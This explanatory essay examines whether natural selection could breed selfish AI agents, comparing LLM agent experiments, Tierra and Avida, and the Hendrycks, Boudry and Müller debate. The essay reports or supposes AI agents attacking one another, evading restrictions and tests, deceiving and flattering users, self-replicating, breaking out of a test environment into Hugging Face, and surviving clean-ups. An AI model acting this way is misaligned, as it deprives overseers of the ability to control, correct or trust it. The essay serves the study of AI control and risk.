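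The design of these experiments suggests that nothing heritable evolved. Agents reproduced, but Masumori and Ikegami describe no mutation and no inheritance of altered instructions. A newborn agent used the same model and basic prompt as every other agent in the run, so differences in reproduction could change the number of agents but not the tendencies that the next generation started with. The agents' attacks and sharing were reactions of a pretrained model to its circumstances.

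Masumori and Ikegami accept a similar view, attributing the survival behaviour to human writing in the training data. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their scarcity test does not support this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect of circumstances. In its survival world, attacks made up 9 to 14% of actions even at moderate pressure. When all agents survived but had to compete for mates, attacks disappeared. The paper calls this condition sexual selection but attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model's response to the prompt, so the agents seem to have reacted to a rule about reproduction before reproduction had time to change them.

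### Separating training, situation and selection

To separate the causes, an experiment has to change one and hold the others still.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami: eight models under scarcity | The model | Prompt and rules, with no inheritance | Effect of training |
| Masumori and Ikegami: the added "game" sentence | One line of the prompt | Model and rules, with no inheritance | Effect of situation |
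| Vallinder and Hughes: three models in the donor game | The model | Game and survival rule | Effect of training on a population's history, but not selection alone |
| Pilgrim and colleagues: markets against random replacement | Whether success affects survival and reproduction | Model, problems and rewriting instruction | Effect of selection |

"Training" here includes both pretraining and the further training that companies do afterward, often to make models helpful and harmless. Finished models from different companies differ in both stages, so Claude's generosity and GPT-4o's attacks could come from either. Testing a model with the same prompt before and after the later training would help separate the effects of the two stages. Until someone does, the claim that human writing gave these agents a survival instinct is plausible but untested.

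Pilgrim and colleagues isolated the effect of selection on accuracy and token use, but no experiment has yet isolated its effect on selfish behaviour, which worries people most. The studies of attacks and generosity either had no inheritance or lacked a control with random survival. There is good evidence that selection can change language-model agents within 25 rounds and that some agents can be selfish without any selection, but much weaker evidence that selection makes them more selfish.

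Other studies start with fixed variants and calculate which would spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's model and the attitude in its prompt as separate genes. Less successful users imitate more successful ones, and each gene occasionally switches to a random alternative. This can show whether users would come to prefer a selfish model or a selfish prompt, but selection can only choose among the models and attitudes present at the start, without refining them.

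*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In populations of 12, newer models kept the cooperative bias of earlier ones. The paper notes an apparent conflict with a study of hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

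Changing the game can reverse the result. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gave agents using the same model, Kimi-K2, three different objectives and calculated which type would spread. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a simple program can return cooperation for cooperation. Agents that maximised their own payoff took over in a grid game about collecting coins. The paper suggests that cooperation was harder to program in the coin game because it required reasoning about space and time. A cooperative variant can thus lose because its model cannot carry out a good cooperative strategy, even where such a strategy would succeed.

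## Designers and markets as selectors

Tierra and the neural ecosystems have no customers, and once a run has started, nobody retrains a variant or withdraws it for behaving badly. People make such decisions about AI models all the time, so it is unclear how much we can learn about AI from Tierra's parasites. A selfish trait here is a heritable trait that helps its bearer replicate more and harms others, with or without a motive. Some writers expect competition between companies to favour selfish traits much as an open environment would. Others compare developers to the breeders who turned wolves into dogs.

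### The case that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI agents, because agents are cheaper and faster than people, and to drop human checks after long periods without errors. Organisations that hold back, he argues, will lose ground to their rivals. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he expects less altruistic ones from other developers to outcompete them.

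One of his examples explains why a selfish agent might win even when people choose which agents to use. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and some extra ones. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain g, that the chance of detection is p, and that detection costs a loss L. The less constrained agent comes out ahead on average when

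g > p × L.

If a less constrained agent gains 10 and has a 5% chance of being detected, only a loss above 200 on detection would remove its advantage. People largely determine that loss by imposing fines, suing, taking their business elsewhere or withdrawing the agent. In Tierra the loss is zero because nobody punishes parasites. Competition therefore favours the less constrained agent only where detection is unlikely or the loss is small.

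Hendrycks also points out that an agent can spread merely by appearing useful. He thinks developers will have even less influence once AI systems design their successors, since many generations could then pass within minutes. But he accepts that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

### Domestication and its limits

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating. This has produced many meek and obedient breeds, though breeders who wanted fighting dogs have produced those as well.

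The philosophers Boudry and Friederich build on Godfrey-Smith's idea that some populations are more typically Darwinian than others. In a typical Darwinian population, small undirected variations accumulate in separate lines of descent. AI engineers can make large, deliberate changes because they partly understand what those changes will do. They also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. And they can foresee some consequences of choosing one system over another. Boudry and Friederich consider this guidance of selection more important than the source of variation, since a breeder can produce tame animals from random mutations.

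Boudry and Friederich's argument seems weakest where it claims that sharing across lineages makes natural selection less effective. They acknowledge that bacteria often exchange genes, yet bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics very effectively. A harmful trait that can move between lineages may spread faster than one that passes only from parent to child. Sharing does make descent harder to trace. The family trees on Hugging Face record a model's parent but not the ideas its developers took from elsewhere.

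Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when the paper appeared, because people decided which ones to develop and release. The paper stresses that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select them for lethality.

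Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety and regulators investigate accidents. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

These examples work best when customers bear the harm and can see it. Passengers hear about crashes, but a company that uses an AI agent may profit from conduct that harms someone else and may never learn of the harm. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has more possible uses than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well, but they reply that neither difference creates selection for selfishness in particular. Breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, and some of their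 potatoes turned out poisonous, but the breeders still controlled which plants reproduced.

A system that understands how people select might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already need to be selfish to hide selfish motives, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require the trait to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

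The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves under Ofria's test weaken this reply, because they evolved both fast replication and a way of concealing it, without having any motive. But fast replication gave them an advantage outside the test, and Boudry and Friederich could still argue that selfishness gives an AI model no such advantage.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time or money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. Many generations of this competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution. Selection would still continue, however, if competing systems made different plans and some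 plans led to more copies than others.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They warn of AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. In their breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, whereas in their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. This distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

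They describe Tierra's succession of parasites, resistant hosts and cheats, and the Avida experiments in which parasites led hosts to evolve more complex functions, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. They conclude that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

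"Reliably" is too strong for these two examples, because Tierra's first parasites depended on a rule that favoured short programs, and researchers injected the parasites in Avida. Avida also rewards programs for completing tasks, which makes it partly a breeder scenario. The two systems show that exploitation can spread when the rules reward it, but they do not show how often the environment of AI agents would reward it.

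Müller and colleagues object to the domestication analogy because breeding animals has rarely made them harder to control. Cows bred to give more milk, for example, are no better at escaping. A figure from their paper, which appears in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts this with selection for cognitive ability, which may weaken human control as it succeeds. Humans control cattle largely because humans are more intelligent, and developers are deliberately reducing that advantage over AI.

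In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is not a strong test, because a program that can only output moves has no way to evade control, so selection has no differences in evasion to act on. An agent that can run code and use the internet has many more ways to evade control.

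Müller and colleagues also argue that control over AI is not centralised. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions spread. Boudry answers that crops and dogs had thousands of breeders too, most of them uncoordinated. In his view, different preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

That is true only if the preferences differ on the trait in question. If nearly every buyer wants a cheaper and more capable agent, a trait that accompanies those qualities can spread everywhere. Public weights also limit what developers can do about a mistake, because a company can stop running a model on its own computers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

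Selection at later stages may also undo earlier efforts. Müller and colleagues argue that even if a company selects for docility, platforms may favour AI that holds users' attention or evades filters, and adversaries may favour AI that is good at attacking. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but attributes the harm to people pursuing profit rather than to blind evolution, as when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. The distinction affects the remedy, though not the size of the harm. A government can fine a tobacco company or change what it may sell, but a self-replicating program has no owner whose incentives a fine could change.

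### How selecting one trait can change another

Biologists have a way to express the disagreement about cognitive ability and control. Selection on one trait also changes a second trait if the two tend to occur together and offspring inherit the combination. They call the change in the second trait a correlated response to selection. If X is the trait that people select and Y is another trait, the average change in Y after one generation is approximately

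ΔȲ = S × C / V.

S is the selected parents' average X minus the population average, and V is the variance of X. C is the heritable covariance, which measures how strongly high values of X in parents are associated with high values of Y in their offspring. The formula assumes that this relationship is roughly linear and that nothing else changes Y between parent and offspring.

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of an AI agent. Let X be an agent's benchmark score, with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). Let Y be the percentage of situations in which the agent works around a restriction, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The developer keeps the 38 best scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, these agents score about 10 points above the population average. Their offspring inherit both traits exactly.

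If the covariance is +20, the average rate of evasion changes by

10 × 20 / 100 = 2 percentage points,

so it rises to 22% although nobody selected for evasion. If the covariance is −20, the rate falls to 18%. Agents that follow restrictions might, for example, also follow benchmark instructions more carefully.

The developer could also measure evasion and deduct 1.25 points from an agent's score for each percentage point of evasion. The following results hold if the developer still keeps the best 38 agents and the combined score also follows a bell curve.

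| Criterion for keeping an agent | Covariance | Change in evasion, percentage points | Change in benchmark score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score alone | +20 | +2.0 | +10.0 |
| Benchmark score alone | −20 | −2.0 | +10.0 |
| Benchmark score minus deduction | +20 | 0 | +8.7 |
| Benchmark score minus deduction | −20 | −3.0 | +9.4 |

When the covariance is positive, this deduction is just enough to stop evasion from rising, but it reduces the benchmark gain by 1.3 points. A competitor that omits the deduction gains the full 10 points. Hendrycks worries about this competitive pressure, which would be weaker if buyers or regulators penalised evasion. Boudry's side of the argument also fits the table, since people who can measure an undesirable trait can select against it even when it accompanies a desirable one.

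Developers can also change a trait by retraining. If extra training lowered every offspring's rate of evasion by three percentage points, it would more than cancel the two-point rise. But both the deduction and the retraining require a measurement that reflects how agents behave in use. If Ofria's test had scored evasion in these agents, it might have favoured those that followed restrictions only during the test.

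Neither self-replicating programs nor evolved neural agents can show which traits vary together in AI systems. Tierra's link between shortness and parasitism has no obvious counterpart in a neural network, whose file size doesn't change when it loses a skill. The foraging robots could show only which traits go together in a small network in a particular arena.

Experiments with language models can measure such relationships directly. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for tokens in a market, accuracy fell as a correlated response to selection for short answers. Measuring how selection for benchmark performance affects evasion would require many variants, tests of both traits, and a record of what the variants' offspring inherited. The covariance between the traits could also differ across groups of models or change as selection proceeds.

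### The exchange in July

PNAS published Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July 2026. It condensed his earlier essay, in which he agreed that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. He pointed out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of their main examples, selects agents by benchmarks that people chose.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues defended their claim that breeding can go wrong. Developers will increasingly have to judge complex AI by its visible behaviour, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If its users then give it a million tasks, they should expect about ten such failures.

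Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently all breeders selected by visible traits, without knowing what produced them. This shows that selection can work without an understanding of mechanisms, but rare failures remain a problem. Thousands of instances of an AI variant may all have the same fault when it is first discovered, whereas a dangerous dog is a single animal.

The two sides also disagree about what deception is. Müller and colleagues think that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, could give AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that language models produce only the appearance of deception, because they continue the kinds of stories they learned from people. In his view, biological deception requires that the deceiver's genes spread as a result, whereas deceiving people has no effect on a deployed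 model's future.

That last claim seems too strong. Users and developers decide which variants persist, and they may prefer one that makes its work look better than it is. Boudry himself describes current AI as sycophantic, and attributes this to pressure to produce obedient and helpful systems. If flattery attracts more users, a variant can benefit from misleading them even if it has no wish to survive. But Boudry also points out that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. The net effect of deception on a variant's success is therefore unknown.

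Müller and colleagues base much of their case on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. They think regulators should plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that precaution can cause harm too, for example when opposition to nuclear power leads to more air pollution from fossil fuels. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how far regulators should restrict development before such agents exist.

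Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot enforce a distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without a way to measure when a system is crossing it. They would assess five properties of a deployed system:

- whether it can replicate itself or start new instances
- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in its successors
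- whether it can produce variation, for example by fine-tuning or rewriting its own code
- whether rewards, markets, survival or anything else favours some variants over others
- whether it has access to an environment such as the web, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh illustrate the urgency with Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while it works. Such an agent can change between releases, so a test of the original version may no longer describe it. They want developers to keep lineage records of these components and to follow certain rules, including that agents must not acquire cloud computing autonomously or deploy themselves without supervision, and that a developer must be able to revoke an agent variant's permission to run.

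Most of these rules test whether a system has a certain ability but set no limit on how much of it is acceptable. A coding agent that saves notes and works from tests would already have some of the five properties. The lineage records could be used to trace responsibility, and if they included test results for parents and offspring, researchers could also use them to estimate how selection on a benchmark changes other traits, as well as the covariance that the two sides currently have to guess.

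### When Tierra would become the closer model

Tierra would become a closer model if AI agents did their own copying. An agent would have to obtain its weights, move them to another computer, start a working copy there and keep it running. Its offspring would need to inherit differences that affected how well they carried out these steps, without a person deciding which of them reproduced. An agent that starts another instance on its developer's platform does not meet these conditions, because the developer still controls the copying and can stop it.

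The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studies the skills such replication would require, including obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. Models have become considerably better at many of these skills in controlled tests. The institute cautions that its test environments are simpler than the real world, and that success in them does not mean a model could sustain its own replication outside them.

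Completing a chain of steps is also harder than completing any one of them. If an agent succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it completes all four in about 41% of attempts (0.8⁴). A population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before it stops running.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, citing a 2025 preprint by Pan and others. They say AI systems have also copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, citing a 2026 preprint by Air and others. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. Both statements can be true if agents can copy themselves in an experiment but cannot obtain resources and survive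 for long without help. Müller and colleagues also note that the existing cases did not result from evolution.

A reader of Boudry's essay objected that AI had already shown such behaviour in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Breaking into other computers could help an agent replicate, but it counts as replication in Tierra's sense only if the agent also installs and runs its own copying machinery there.

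If AI agents started to replicate and vary on their own, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. For example, suppose 100 agents in a population of 10,000 have a heritable ability to evade detection, and a clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the evasive ones. That leaves 99 ordinary agents and 50 evasive ones, which raises the evasive share from 1% to about 34%. The clean-up has still removed over 98% of the population, and a second one could remove the rest if it came before the survivors multiplied. Müller and colleagues, like many biologists, compare this kind of selection to antibiotic resistance, and for this reason they want human control over replication to be complete.

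Boudry expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Neither precedent fits feral AI well. Most computer viruses do not mutate on their own, as he and Friederich note in their joint paper, so defenders have mainly faced viruses written by other people. Parasites that kill all their hosts lose what they live on. Feral AI would also depend on its hosts for now, because people maintain the computers and electricity it would need, but that dependence could weaken if AI systems learned to maintain these themselves.
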